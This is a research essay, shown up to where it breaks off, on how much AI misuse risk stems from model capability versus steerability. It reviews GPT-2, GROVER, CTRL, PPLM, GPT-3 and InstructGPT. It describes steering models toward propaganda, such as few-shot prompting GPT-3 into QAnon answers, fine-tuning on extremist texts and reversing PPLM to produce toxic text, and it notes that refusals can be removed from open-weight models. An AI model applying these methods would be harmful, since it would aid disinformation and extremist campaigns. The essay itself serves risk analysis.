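# Capability and Controllability in AI Misuse: How Much Risk Comes from What a Model Can Do, and How Much from Steering It

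## Capability, control and misuse potential defined

Generative AI models produce text, images or computer code in response to a request. They can do most of the same things for dishonest users as for honest ones, and people already use them to write scams and to help with cyberattacks. How much a model adds to this kind of harm depends partly on what it can do, usually called its capability, and partly on whether users can get it to do the particular thing they need, called its controllability or steerability. A model can be high in one and low in the other.

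By 2022 OpenAI, the American company that later released ChatGPT, had two versions of one language model, GPT-3 and InstructGPT. GPT-3, from 2020, wrote fluent text on almost any subject, but when a user asked it to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might write about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang instead. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's research on making models do what people intend, gave this example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He explained that GPT-3 only predicted how such a text might continue on a random web page. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on human demonstrations and ratings, answered with a single plain sentence about people who went to the Moon and took pictures. GPT-3 very probably had the knowledge needed to write that sentence, but its users had no dependable way to get it.

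Anyone who wanted propaganda or malicious code from GPT-3 had the same problem. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, gave immature methods for "controlling" output as one reason skilled attackers might not bother with language models.

### The terms

Capability is what a model can do on a task when someone has prompted, trained and equipped it as well as possible. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use a looser definition, which ties capability to performance "in specific conditions". For misuse the best case matters more, because an attacker need not use a model the way its testers did. Elicitation means drawing a capability out through prompts, training or tools. Nobody observes the best case directly, so a test result is a lower bound that depends on how hard the testers tried. OpenAI's *Aligning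 language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the training of InstructGPT as elicitation, in that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. This training took less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training, so it could hardly have taught the model much that was new.

Controllability is how reliably a person can make a model's outputs serve a chosen goal, and how much time, effort and money that takes. The definition includes these resources because a model that gives the wanted output once in a hundred tries is controllable enough for someone who can easily check a hundred outputs, but nearly useless to someone who gets only one try.

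A base model is one that its developer has trained only to predict text, such as GPT-3. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. It includes instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow typed requests, and refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful ones. A model has open weights when the developer publishes its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its outputs, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop so that it can work towards a goal. A single technique can add both capability and control. For example, a scaffold with a search tool lets a model do more and also spares the user from steering every step.

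Uplift is how much better people do with a model than people who have only the internet or other existing tools. Usage varies, however, so two uplift figures may measure quite different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, count any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute defines uplift in terms of bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the word for differences between successive versions of a model, with no human participants.

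Misuse potential is the harm people could deliberately do with a model beyond what they could do without it. It depends partly on factors outside the model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a capability as "value neutral" and risky only through what somebody intends and does. A model's misuse potential falls when defences improve or an equally good rival appears, and rises when more people are willing to use it for harm.

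### An illustrative model

Some simple arithmetic shows how these quantities fit together. The numbers are invented and the model is only an illustration. Let C be capability, the chance that a model at its best gets the intellectual part of a harmful task right. Let S be control, the share of that best case which a given user can draw out. Realised performance is then

P = C × S

Suppose that over some years capability rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and control from 0.1 to 0.9. Performance rises from 0.02 to 0.72, a gain of 0.70. How much of the gain comes from control depends on whether capability or control changes first.

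| Order of the changes | Gain credited to capability | Gain credited to control |
|---|---|---|
| Capability first, then control | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Control first, then capability | 0.54 | 0.16 |

If capability rises while control is still at 0.1, it adds 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06. If it rises after control has reached 0.9, the same improvement adds 0.54. Capability alone would have added 0.06 and control alone 0.16, and the remaining 0.48 appears only when both have changed. Averaging over the two orders assigns 0.30 to capability and 0.40 to control, but that is a convention for dividing a joint product. Because the two factors multiply, there is no single correct figure for the share of the risk due to control.

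We can still measure the effect of one factor by holding the other fixed. With control at 0.1, a fourfold rise in capability lifts performance only from 0.02 to 0.08. We can also ask which factor limits performance more at a given time. At the start, perfect control would raise performance to 0.2 and perfect capability would raise it only to 0.1, so control is the tighter limit. By the end, perfect control would give 0.8 and perfect capability 0.9, so capability is the slightly tighter limit. A correct claim that weak control limits misuse can therefore stop being true within a few years.

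Uplift is performance minus the chance of success without the model. If the same user has a 0.3 chance of getting the intellectual part right with a search engine and some books, a model that delivers 0.02 gives them no uplift. Better capability alone (0.08) or better control alone (0.18) does not help either, because both figures are still below 0.3. With both, performance is 0.72 and the uplift is 0.42. This assumes that the user picks the better source. In practice people combine sources, so some uplift might appear at lower performance, and people who trust a bad model can end up worse off than people who have none.

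Some steps happen outside the model, such as obtaining materials, doing skilled work by hand or getting a message in front of an audience. If the user has a 0.1 chance of managing those steps and the model doesn't help with them, the uplift for the whole undertaking shrinks from 0.42 to 0.042. The overall chance of success cannot exceed 0.1, however capable and controllable the model is. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) similarly divides propaganda into building a model, getting access to it, spreading the content and changing what people believe. Control over a model's text affects only some of these stages. With a scaffold that lets a model post messages by itself, however, some of the distribution no longer happens outside the model.

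Multiplying factors in this way has precedents in risk analysis. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk as the frequency with which people start a harmful sequence of events, times the probability that the sequence is completed, times the size of the harm. It first estimates a baseline for attackers who use little or no AI. It also quotes a shorter formula by Wisakanto and colleagues, in which the probability of a harmful scenario is the probability that a capability exists, times the probability that someone misuses it, times the probability that the misuse leads to harm. Neither formula has a separate term for control. In the first, control would affect two terms, since better control makes each attempt more likely to succeed and easier control may attract people who would otherwise not have tried. P = C × S leaves out the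 second effect, so it probably understates how much control matters.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish three scores for a harmful task: one for people alone, one for the AI alone, and one for people with the AI. The score for the AI alone roughly measures capability, if the testers elicited that capability well. If that score is high and people with the AI still do poorly, the likely cause is poor control or a step that the AI cannot do for them.

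### How researchers measure steerability

When a user fails to get what they want from a model, either the model could not produce it or the user could not steer the model to it, and most tests do not separate the two. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) isolates steering by showing people an image that a model has already made and asking them to reproduce it with the same model. Since the model has made the image once, any failure is a failure of steering. Across ten image models, with five tries per image, other people rated 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. Practice hardly helped, since the fifth try was closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. In a smaller test with five language models and news headlines, raters were very satisfied with only 17% of the results.

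That is a demanding test, and misuse is often easier. A fraudster does not need one particular email, since any convincing one will do. A second experiment by Vafa and colleagues is more useful for the present question because it kept the image model fixed and changed only how users steered it. The chance that a user's last image beat their first was 55% when users rewrote their prompts, and 74% when they instead picked from suggested variations that the researchers had optimised for the purpose.

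Vafa and colleagues also write a user's total shortfall as the gap between the best conceivable output and the best the model can produce, plus the gap between the model's best and what the user got. This splits the shortfall at any one moment, but it does not settle the attribution problem. In the illustration above, the model's own gap falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the steering gap from 0.18 to 0.08. By this measure, capability would account for 0.60 of the 0.70 improvement, which differs from both rows of the table.

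Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, look at the kind of error a user gets. They had models rewrite texts, and scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, so that every text becomes a point in a four-dimensional space. Steering error is the straight-line distance between the point the user asked for and the point the model reached. They then split this error in two:

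- **Miscalibration** is doing too much or too little of what the user asked. It is the error along the direction of the request, divided by the size of the requested change.
- **Side effects** are changes that the user did not ask for. The measure, which they call orthogonality, is the error at right angles to the request, divided by the distance the text actually moved.

A user might want a text made 0.4 harder to read with no change in formality. Suppose the model makes it 0.3 harder and 0.4 more formal. Miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25, which is not bad. But the text has moved 0.5 in total, so the side-effect score is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8, and the steering error is about 0.41. A test that measured only whether the text became harder to read would have counted this as a success.

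In 2,048 such requests, the best of the Llama models, Meta's open-weight family, had a median steering error of 0.452, against 0.770 for random guessing. Increasing model size reduced miscalibration much more than side effects. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 in the 70-billion-parameter version, but side effects stayed severe in every model, and even the best Llama scored 0.718 on them. Part of the reason is that some attributes are correlated. The models tended to make a text more formal when a user asked for a harder one, and they did worst on requests that departed from this pattern.

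Chang and colleagues then tried to improve control. More elaborate prompts did little to reduce side effects. Taking the best of four answers from the small 8-billion-parameter Llama brought the median error down to 0.404, lower than any tested model managed with a single answer, so the small model could already produce better outputs but rarely did. However, each doubling of the number of tries cut the median error by at most 0.031, and someone has to be able to recognise the best answer. On a simpler version of the task with two attributes, fine-tuning cut the average error from 0.300 to 0.119, whereas picking the best of 128 answers from the original model reached only 0.210. Fine-tuning did not reduce side effects, which measured 0.147 before and 0.160 after.

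That study tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the goals concern style. How far its results apply to misuse depends on whether a side effect spoils the harmful goal. For example, a scam email that comes out too formal may still work, but a program with an unrequested change may not run.

A model's controllability also varies from task to task. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) borrows definitions from control theory, the engineering discipline behind autopilots and thermostats. An output is reachable if some input leads to it from a given starting conversation. A model is controllable over a set of outputs if all of them are reachable from every starting conversation or, in the practical version, from nearly every one. Calibration is a separate measure of whether the output matches what the user requested. One small model, Gemma3-4B, was almost perfectly calibrated when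 users asked for even or odd numbers and poorly calibrated when they asked for a degree of formality. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds that control often weakens as requests become more detailed. So S in the illustration needs a separate value for each task and each kind of user. S is probably not independent of C either, because larger models in the same family were more controllable in *GenCtrl*'s tests. When both rise together, it is hard to tell from the historical record what effect either would have had alone.

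### Authorised and unauthorised control

For misuse, it also matters whether the developer wants the user to have this control. Authorised control is steering the developer intends to allow, while unauthorised control is steering towards outputs the developer has tried to forbid. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, makes much the same distinction and describes a dilemma that follows from it. Developers want a model to respond strongly to their own steering, such as instructions to stop or refuse, but attackers can also use prompts and fine-tuning to steer it.

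In the illustration, S now takes two values, 0.9 for authorised control and 0.1 for unauthorised control, while capability is 0.8. Performance is therefore 0.72 on a permitted request and 0.08 on a forbidden one of equal difficulty. Refusal training produced this difference without changing capability. A tester who sees 0.08 and concludes that the model cannot do the task has mistaken the effect of the safeguard for a lack of capability. If someone removes the refusals, performance on the forbidden request can rise towards 0.72 without the model learning anything new.

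Open weights matter to this argument because anyone who holds them can fine-tune or edit the model directly, which Hoscilowicz argues narrows the gap between authorised and unauthorised control. A company that keeps the weights and serves the model online can watch for misuse and update its safeguards, though users may still get round them with clever prompts. Hoscilowicz regards withholding the weights as the only widely deployed way to keep authorised and unauthorised control separate. Researchers are studying an alternative called unlearning, which tries to delete a dangerous ability from the model. If it worked, it would lower C for that task, and who controlled the model would matter much less.

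Some misuse requires only authorised control, which developers improve whenever they make a model better at following ordinary requests. A campaign volunteer and somebody who runs twenty fake accounts might both ask for twenty friendly posts in favour of a tax cut. The request breaks no rule on its face and reads the same from either of them, so refusal training gives the model little basis for refusing the fraudulent user.

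## 2019–2021: GPT-2, GPT-3 and the claim that weak control limited misuse

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It was a base model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of coherent English, and it came in four sizes, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion. OpenAI published only the smallest at first, then the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model in November. The company called this a staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains why OpenAI chose this approach and reports what happened during the release.

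OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of GPT-2 because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It worried more about these versions than the smaller ones because they produced coherent text more reliably. The delay gave OpenAI time to study each version before releasing the next, and gave the public time to get used to the idea that a machine might have written what they were reading.

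### What OpenAI found while it waited

OpenAI sorted possible attackers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier was people with few skills who had ideological motives or were just curious. The middle tier was programmers able to build something malicious, such as a spam tool. The top tier was advanced persistent threats, the security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those working for a state.

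To learn about less skilled attackers, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. People there discussed misusing GPT-2, but this followed the press coverage of its launch and had declined by mid-May. Participants showed little understanding of machine learning. A few announced plans and some talked about spam and phishing, but Solaiman and colleagues found no code or documentation suggesting that anyone had acted on these ideas. Programmers had also connected GPT-2 to Reddit and Discord, two discussion platforms that malicious groups use, but OpenAI saw little immediate risk in that either.

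This kind of monitoring reveals very little about state agencies, which do not plan operations on public forums. OpenAI acknowledged this and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. So its finding of minimal misuse is fairly good evidence about amateurs but poor evidence about the people most able to use the model.

The same report contains an early version of the claim that weak control limited misuse. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that it was still difficult to get a model "to consistently generate convincing template messages without significant human oversight". They expected this difficulty to create demand for a public service that would steer the model for its users. They compared such a service to DeepFakes, an app for swapping faces in videos, and LOIC, a simple program for flooding websites with traffic, both of which let unskilled people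 do things that had previously taken skill.

OpenAI gave several reasons for publishing the full model in November. It had seen little misuse and many useful applications, such as grammar correction and code completion, and it had built a detector that recognised the largest model's text with about 95% accuracy. Withholding the model had also become less effective, because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released smaller versions, and researchers at Brown University had published a similar model. Some of these reasons would have applied to a dangerous model too, so the release doesn't show that OpenAI thought GPT-2 was harmless.

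### Picking and fine-tuning as forms of control

OpenAI gave some outside researchers early access to the larger versions of GPT-2. Two of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch, tested whether readers would believe the model's news stories. They gave each version the opening of a real *New York Times* article, had it write 20 continuations, and kept the three or four most readable. (Another note in the report gives the selection as two or three out of 25.) Readers considered the stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions scored about 75%, which was statistically similar to the real article.

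Kreps and McCain then repeated the test without hand-picking the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each version from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and similar text, but nobody screened the stories for quality. For each version, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest, and the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Many readers could not follow the logic of what they read, and one complained that the story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars. None of them said that a machine might have written the story.

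The first test counted how often readers found a story credible and the second averaged ratings on a ten-point scale, so the difference between their results does not measure how much picking the best drafts helped. The picking must have helped somewhat, though, by adding control. It does not change the model, but the user gets more out of it by spending time reading drafts.

Suppose that each draft has an independent chance p of being good enough. Someone who reads n drafts then finds at least one good one with probability

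1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each draft has a 15% chance of being good enough (p = 0.15), the chance of getting at least one good draft is 68% with seven drafts and 96% with twenty. A person who wants three convincing articles can read that many drafts for each one, but a person who wants ten thousand comments a day probably can't.

Kreps and McCain also noted that their earlier hand-picking had hidden some of the differences between versions, because it left out the worse outputs. A patient editor could therefore get from a weaker model part of what a stronger one would have produced unaided. Withholding the largest GPT-2 probably hindered bulk spam more than it hindered a small team that checked the outputs.

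Fine-tuning is another way to control a model's output. Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie of the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism tried it on GPT-2. They compiled four sets of extremist texts: white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set, then generated about 50 outputs per copy from the same neutral opening phrase to see whether each copy would stick to the ideology of its texts.

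There was no good way to score ideology directly, so the team looked at each copy's ten most distinctive words and tested whether a topic-sorting program could separate the outputs. Both methods showed mostly clear divisions, although in one analysis right-wing extremism did not stand out as a topic of its own. The white supremacist copy had learned the vocabulary of a manifesto without reliably learning its author's position. In one output, it attacked Christianity and imperialism for several lines before it returned to attacking Islam. The researchers thought it had probably drawn on a part of the manifesto that lays out opposing arguments in order to refute them.

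Word counts can't show that a text makes a coherent case, and the team had not yet carried out its planned survey of readers. The experiment does show that people outside OpenAI could push GPT-2 towards a chosen ideology with a fairly small collection of text, though each ideology required a separate round of training.

### GROVER, CTRL and PPLM

Meanwhile, other researchers were working on more direct ways to steer models. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* that recent large models produced realistic text but were hard to control. A user could write an opening and hope that the model would continue in the same spirit, but the opening might not convey what the user wanted. This matters for fake news because the people writing it need a story that will spread widely or serve their agenda.

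Zellers and colleagues therefore built GROVER, a model with the same design and maximum size as GPT-2, and trained it on 120 gigabytes of news. GROVER treats an article as five fields: website, date, authors, headline and body. In training, the researchers randomly split each article's fields into two groups and had the model predict one group from the other, so a user can fill in any of the fields and GROVER writes the rest. For example, given a website, a date and a headline, it writes a body in the style of that site. It can then generate an author and replace the headline with one that fits the body better.

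The researchers had paid raters judge 100 articles of each type, with three raters per article. Articles from real propaganda websites scored 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, while articles GROVER wrote from the same details scored 2.42. GROVER's versions matched their headlines slightly less well than the human ones, at 2.64 against 2.85, so the gain in apparent trustworthiness came with a small loss of control. On ordinary news, human journalists still scored higher than GROVER.

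*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) used labels instead of fields. The software company Salesforce openly released the model, which had 1.63 billion parameters and was trained on 140 gigabytes of text. Every training passage began with a control code that named its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. The model therefore learned p(x | c), the probability of a text x given its code c, whereas an ordinary language model learns p(x), the probability of the text alone. Given the prompt "A knife", it wrote a scene with a screaming woman and a giant spider under the code for horror stories, and a four-star review of a kitchen knife under the code for reviews. Some training passages also included their web address, and users could make up new addresses to suggest a date or a subject.

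GROVER and CTRL each took about two weeks to train on 256 processor cores, and their controls were fixed from then on. A user who wanted a kind of control that the designers had not thought of had to train again. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, got round this by steering an ordinary GPT-2 from outside, a method they called PPLM. It combines the language model with a much smaller attribute model, which estimates how likely a text is to have some attribute a, such as being about science or being positive in tone. The combination follows from Bayes' rule:

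p(x | a) ∝ p(x) × p(a | x)

Here p(x) comes from GPT-2 and p(a | x) from the attribute model. The attribute model can be as simple as a list of words on a topic, which needs no training at all, or a classifier with about a thousand parameters for each attribute. GPT-2 writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word), and PPLM steps in before each one:

1. The attribute model estimates how well the text so far fits the attribute.
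2. The software works out which small changes to GPT-2's internal record of the text would improve the fit, and makes between three and ten of them. A counterweight keeps the result close to what GPT-2 would have written anyway, so that the text stays fluent.
3. GPT-2 chooses the next token from the altered record.

Dathathri and colleagues also tried picking the best of several samples, using the attribute model instead of a person to choose. They tested steering and picking separately and together, so their results show what each contributed. Human judges assessed topic and tone, and rated fluency from 1 to 5.

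| Method | Matches topic | Matches tone | Fluency (topic test) | Fluency (tone test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 11.1% | 19.3% | 3.60 | 3.54 |
| Picking only | 15.8% | 41.5% | 3.68 | 3.65 |
| Steering only | 46.9% | 39.6% | 3.39 | 2.79 |
| Steering and picking | 51.7% | 73.7% | 3.52 | 3.29 |

Picking alone more than doubled the share of passages with the right tone but hardly raised the share on topic. Dathathri and colleagues explain that plain GPT-2 already writes plenty of negative sentences, for example, so there is something to pick from. The quality of the judge probably mattered too, since a list of words is not very good at judging whether a passage is on topic. If every draft had an independent 11.1% chance of being on topic, a perfect judge choosing between only two drafts would succeed about 21% of the time, compared with the 15.8% in the table.

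Even with both methods, almost half of the texts missed a topic as broad as "space" or "politics". A propagandist usually wants something much narrower, such as a particular accusation against a particular minister. But controlling a model had come to take far fewer resources within a year, since PPLM did about as well as CTRL in direct comparisons (56% against 50% on topic, 70% against 77% on tone) without retraining the large model.

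PPLM could also steer a model away from an attribute. Certain strings of text made GPT-2 produce toxic output 63.6% of the time, and steering against toxicity reduced this to 4.6%. Dathathri and colleagues pointed out that somebody could reverse the steering direction to generate toxic language.

Solaiman and colleagues listed "more controllable text generation" among four trends to watch, with GROVER, CTRL and PPLM as examples. Another trend was easier-to-use tools. In 2019, training and running a model took some knowledge of machine learning, but websites such as Talk to Transformer already let anyone try one in a browser. Solaiman and colleagues expected this trend to help less skilled attackers close some of the gap with skilled ones. They also proposed that comparisons of two models' misuse potential consider the time and expertise needed to produce text of a given quality with and without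 each model, which is close to what researchers now call uplift.

### GPT-3 and its threat assessment

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. Developers typically adapted earlier models to a task by fine-tuning them on thousands of examples. GPT-3 users could instead steer the model by putting examples in the prompt, often between 10 and 100, and the model would continue the pattern. This did not change the model's parameters and required no programming skill.

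*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reported that larger models usually gained more from examples in a prompt than smaller ones did. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with much the same method as GPT-2, mainly scaling it up, so a single change increased both what the model could do and how easily people could direct it.

OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API) instead of publishing the model's weights. Customers sent prompts to OpenAI's computers and received the model's text in return. This was roughly the easy public service that the GPT-2 report had warned about, except that OpenAI could decide who used it and inspect the output. According to VentureBeat's *Cutting-edge language models can produce convincing misinformation if we don't stop them*, the company was experimenting with filters that would catch antisemitic text and let through neutral text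 about Judaism.

OpenAI's assessment of who might misuse GPT-3 takes up about a page of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Its argument runs as follows.

1. Many harmful activities, including misinformation, spam, phishing and fraudulent essays, depend on people who can write well enough. A model that writes well removes this obstacle, so misuse potential rises with the quality of the text.
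2. Attackers of low or moderate skill had discussed misuse after GPT-2 came out. Since then OpenAI had seen fewer experiments and no successful use. The threat from these attackers was not immediate, but "significant improvements in reliability could change this".
3. Skilled groups do not discuss their plans in public, so OpenAI consulted professional threat analysts. Since GPT-2's release there had been no discernible change in the kinds of operation that might benefit from language models.
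4. Language models might not be worth a large investment for skilled groups. There had been no convincing demonstration that they were significantly better than existing ways to produce text, and methods for "controlling" what they wrote were "still at a very early stage".
5. Attackers favour methods that are cheap and easy to run. A language model's output varies at random, and a person has to check it, which restricts the scale of an operation.

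OpenAI's researchers concluded that developers would probably build models "sufficiently consistent and steerable" to be of greater interest to attackers at some point.

The paper gives weak control as one of two reasons why skilled groups "may not" have found the models worthwhile. The other reason, that nobody had shown the models to be better than existing methods, would have been enough by itself. The assessment also begins with the quality of the text, which is a matter of capability. This is consistent with the illustrative model above, in which capability and control multiply. But the paper's claim is more modest than later summaries might suggest, and it does not support the idea that control was the only thing missing.

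Another problem with the evidence is that GPT-3 was new, so everything OpenAI and its analysts knew about attackers' behaviour dated from the time of GPT-2 and similar models. GPT-2 was hard to control, but its stories also became incoherent. Attackers could have ignored it for either reason, and their lack of interest doesn't show which. They may also have used it without anyone noticing, because text that passes for human writing is hard to detect.

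The paper illustrates the reliability problem with a disinformation bot whose posts are coherent 99% of the time. The other 1% would give it away, so someone still has to filter the posts. How much this matters depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a worker needs two minutes to write a post and ten seconds to check one. A thousand posts then take about 33 hours to write by hand and less than three hours to check. The paper accepts that the bot could reduce the labour needed, but the operator still can't let it post a million messages unchecked.

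Bad posts also hurt some operators more than others. Ten incoherent messages in a thousand would hardly bother a spammer with disposable accounts, but they could ruin an account that someone had spent a year building up to look like a real person's.

### Testing the claim on GPT-3

Within months, the same centre at Middlebury carried out the first outside test of GPT-3 for extremist use. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) used API access from a programme for academics for *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*. In their earlier work, fine-tuning GPT-2 had taken 10 to 12 hours on a rented computer, and the fine-tuned model could not easily switch to a different ideology. A copy trained on manifestos also wrote everything like a manifesto. With GPT-3, they needed only a few sample posts or paragraphs in the prompt.

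McGuffie and Newhouse's most informative test concerned QAnon, an American conspiracy theory about a secret elite. Without any examples in the prompt, GPT-3 gave neutral and mostly accurate answers about it, including that there was no evidence for the supposed insider behind it. When they put three example questions with conspiratorial answers before the same questions, GPT-3 consistently answered as a believer would. The model and its knowledge were the same in both cases, so the change came from steering it with a few lines of text.

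GPT-3 could also imitate multi-user threads from a neo-Nazi forum. It wrote antisemitic comments in Russian from English descriptions, though with more grammatical mistakes than in English. To avoid overstating the model's ability, McGuffie and Newhouse published only examples from their first or second attempt at a prompt. They concluded that without safeguards, extremists would probably use the model successfully after little experimentation.

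This is hard to reconcile with the view that control was at a very early stage. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* had itself introduced a general method of control that took little effort to use, though it presented the method as a way to perform tasks, not to direct propaganda. The method evidently worked for controlling tone, style and point of view.

However, McGuffie and Newhouse did not show that it worked every time. They published selected examples and no failure rate, so their study has little bearing on the 99% bot. They also did not test the texts on readers, but recommended a survey to do so. By late 2020, people could easily steer GPT-3, but they did not know whether it would keep producing the intended kind of text without supervision.

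"The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models" (2020) called OpenAI's preventive measures strong and treated copies of GPT-3 without such measures as the main risk. Running a model of that size still took the resources of a large company. On this view, restricted access and the cost of computers limited misuse more than the difficulty of controlling the model did.

The following year, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a larger study, *Truth, Lies, and Automation*. The researchers paired GPT-3 with a person who wrote the prompt and, for some tasks, selected or edited the output. They tested this pairing on six tasks from real disinformation campaigns.

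CSET reported that GPT-3 excelled at writing short messages on a single theme, such as climate change denial, and needed the least help with them. It did well at turning a headline into a medium-length story, and fine-tuning made it consistent. It did reasonably well at rewriting news articles to suit a different worldview, though that test was small. It imitated QAnon's style easily, but the researchers could not tell how potential followers would respond. A person and the model together needed only minutes to produce credible messages aimed at particular groups.

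The sixth task was persuasion, which the researchers did test on readers. After people had read five short messages against sanctions on China, the share who opposed sanctions doubled. GPT-3 wrote the messages and humans selected them, so the effect can't be credited to GPT-3 alone. The doubling also doesn't show whether human writers would have done better or worse, a comparison that later experiments made.

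The results across the tasks are consistent with control being the limit. People had the least to do when almost any message on the theme would serve, and more when the message had to suit a particular audience. But CSET also found that control mattered less for disinformation than for other writing. GPT-3 tended to lose focus and take extreme positions, which would be a serious fault in a newspaper but a much smaller one in a campaign meant to provoke people.

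In Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale*, Andrew Lohn of CSET said that fine-tuning a GPT model to write like the *New York Times* took only a fairly small dataset and half an hour of training.

Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes CSET's conclusion that no existing autonomous system could replace all of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that relied on hundreds of people to interfere in the 2016 American election. But CSET expected GPT-3 to let fewer operators produce messages of moderate to high quality on a much larger scale.

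Together, the two studies support a narrower claim than OpenAI's. Weak control prevented GPT-3 from working unattended, but a competent person could still get useful propaganda out of it quickly, and most serious attackers have such people.

### Whether attackers needed the models

Another explanation for the lack of interest is that attackers already had methods that worked. Zellers and colleagues noted in 2019 that people wrote most online disinformation by hand. OpenAI observed that phishing was already popular with every kind of attacker because it was cheap, easy and effective. The Middlebury team added that extremists who flood a discussion may not care much what their posts say, as long as they roughly respond to the topic. Such attackers would gain little from better prose.

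Solaiman and colleagues found that technology companies also relied heavily on signals other than the text to catch campaigns, such as shared internet addresses, the timing of posts and connections between accounts. The researchers found this somewhat reassuring, because a change in how attackers produce text would not be enough to make large-scale misuse possible. CSET similarly advised defenders to concentrate on fake accounts and other infrastructure and worry less about who or what wrote the words. If attackers were limited mainly by their supply of accounts, even a perfectly steerable model would have helped them only a little.

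This explanation and the one about control overlap more than they seem to. Generating text was nearly free by 2020. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, a hundred pages from GPT-3 took about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or a few cents' worth of energy. The main running cost was the labour of checking. If r is the time needed to check one output, p the share of outputs that are usable and w the time needed to write one by hand, then the model saves labour when

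r / p < w

Better control raises p, the share of posts that are usable, and so reduces the checking time per usable post. Existing methods that take little labour reduce the writing time the model can save. If checking a post takes ten seconds and writing one takes two minutes, the model breaks even when p is about 0.08, or one usable post in twelve, so it could save labour on such posts even without good control. But someone who sends the same phishing email to a million people spends almost no writing time per message, so no improvement in control would make the model worthwhile for them.

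The inequality leaves out the cost of getting started. An attacker had to find or train people who could run a model, obtain computers and connect the output to accounts. OpenAI's assessment gives no figures for these costs or for the cost of human writers, so the conclusion that models were not worth the investment is hard to check.

CTRL provides a partial test of whether weak control limited misuse. Anyone could download it from September 2019, and it offered much more control than GPT-2 at about the same size. If weak control had been the main obstacle, some attackers should have started using CTRL. Yet the analysts OpenAI consulted for the GPT-3 paper had noticed no change in relevant operations. This is some evidence that weak capability or cheaper alternatives mattered more than weak control. It isn't strong evidence, because CTRL's codes selected a kind of source rather than a political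 message, and the analysts might have missed a small operation.

GPT-3 was more capable and easier to steer than GPT-2, but attackers could not download it. No openly available model in these years was as capable and easy to steer as GPT-3, so there is no case in which attackers had open access to such a model and did not misuse it.

Less skilled attackers may have faced a more basic obstacle. The forum users of 2019 lacked the skill to do much with GPT-2 at all, so they never got as far as trying to steer it. Their difficulty also counts as weak control because of the effort involved in using the model, although better steering methods like PPLM would not have helped them. In January 2023, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* still stated that using language models well took operational know-how and infrastructure. It listed the arrival of easy tools as a critical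 unknown, because such tools could lead existing propagandists with no background in machine learning to start using the models.

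## From 2022: Instruction tuning and refusal training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows typed requests. The paper's results come close to separating control from capability, which was not possible with the evidence from 2019 to 2021.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

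OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labelers. Most of the prompts came from customers trying early versions of InstructGPT, but the labelers had to write the first ones because GPT-3's customers rarely wrote plain instructions. The training had three steps.

1. Labelers wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a score for how much a labeler would probably like it.
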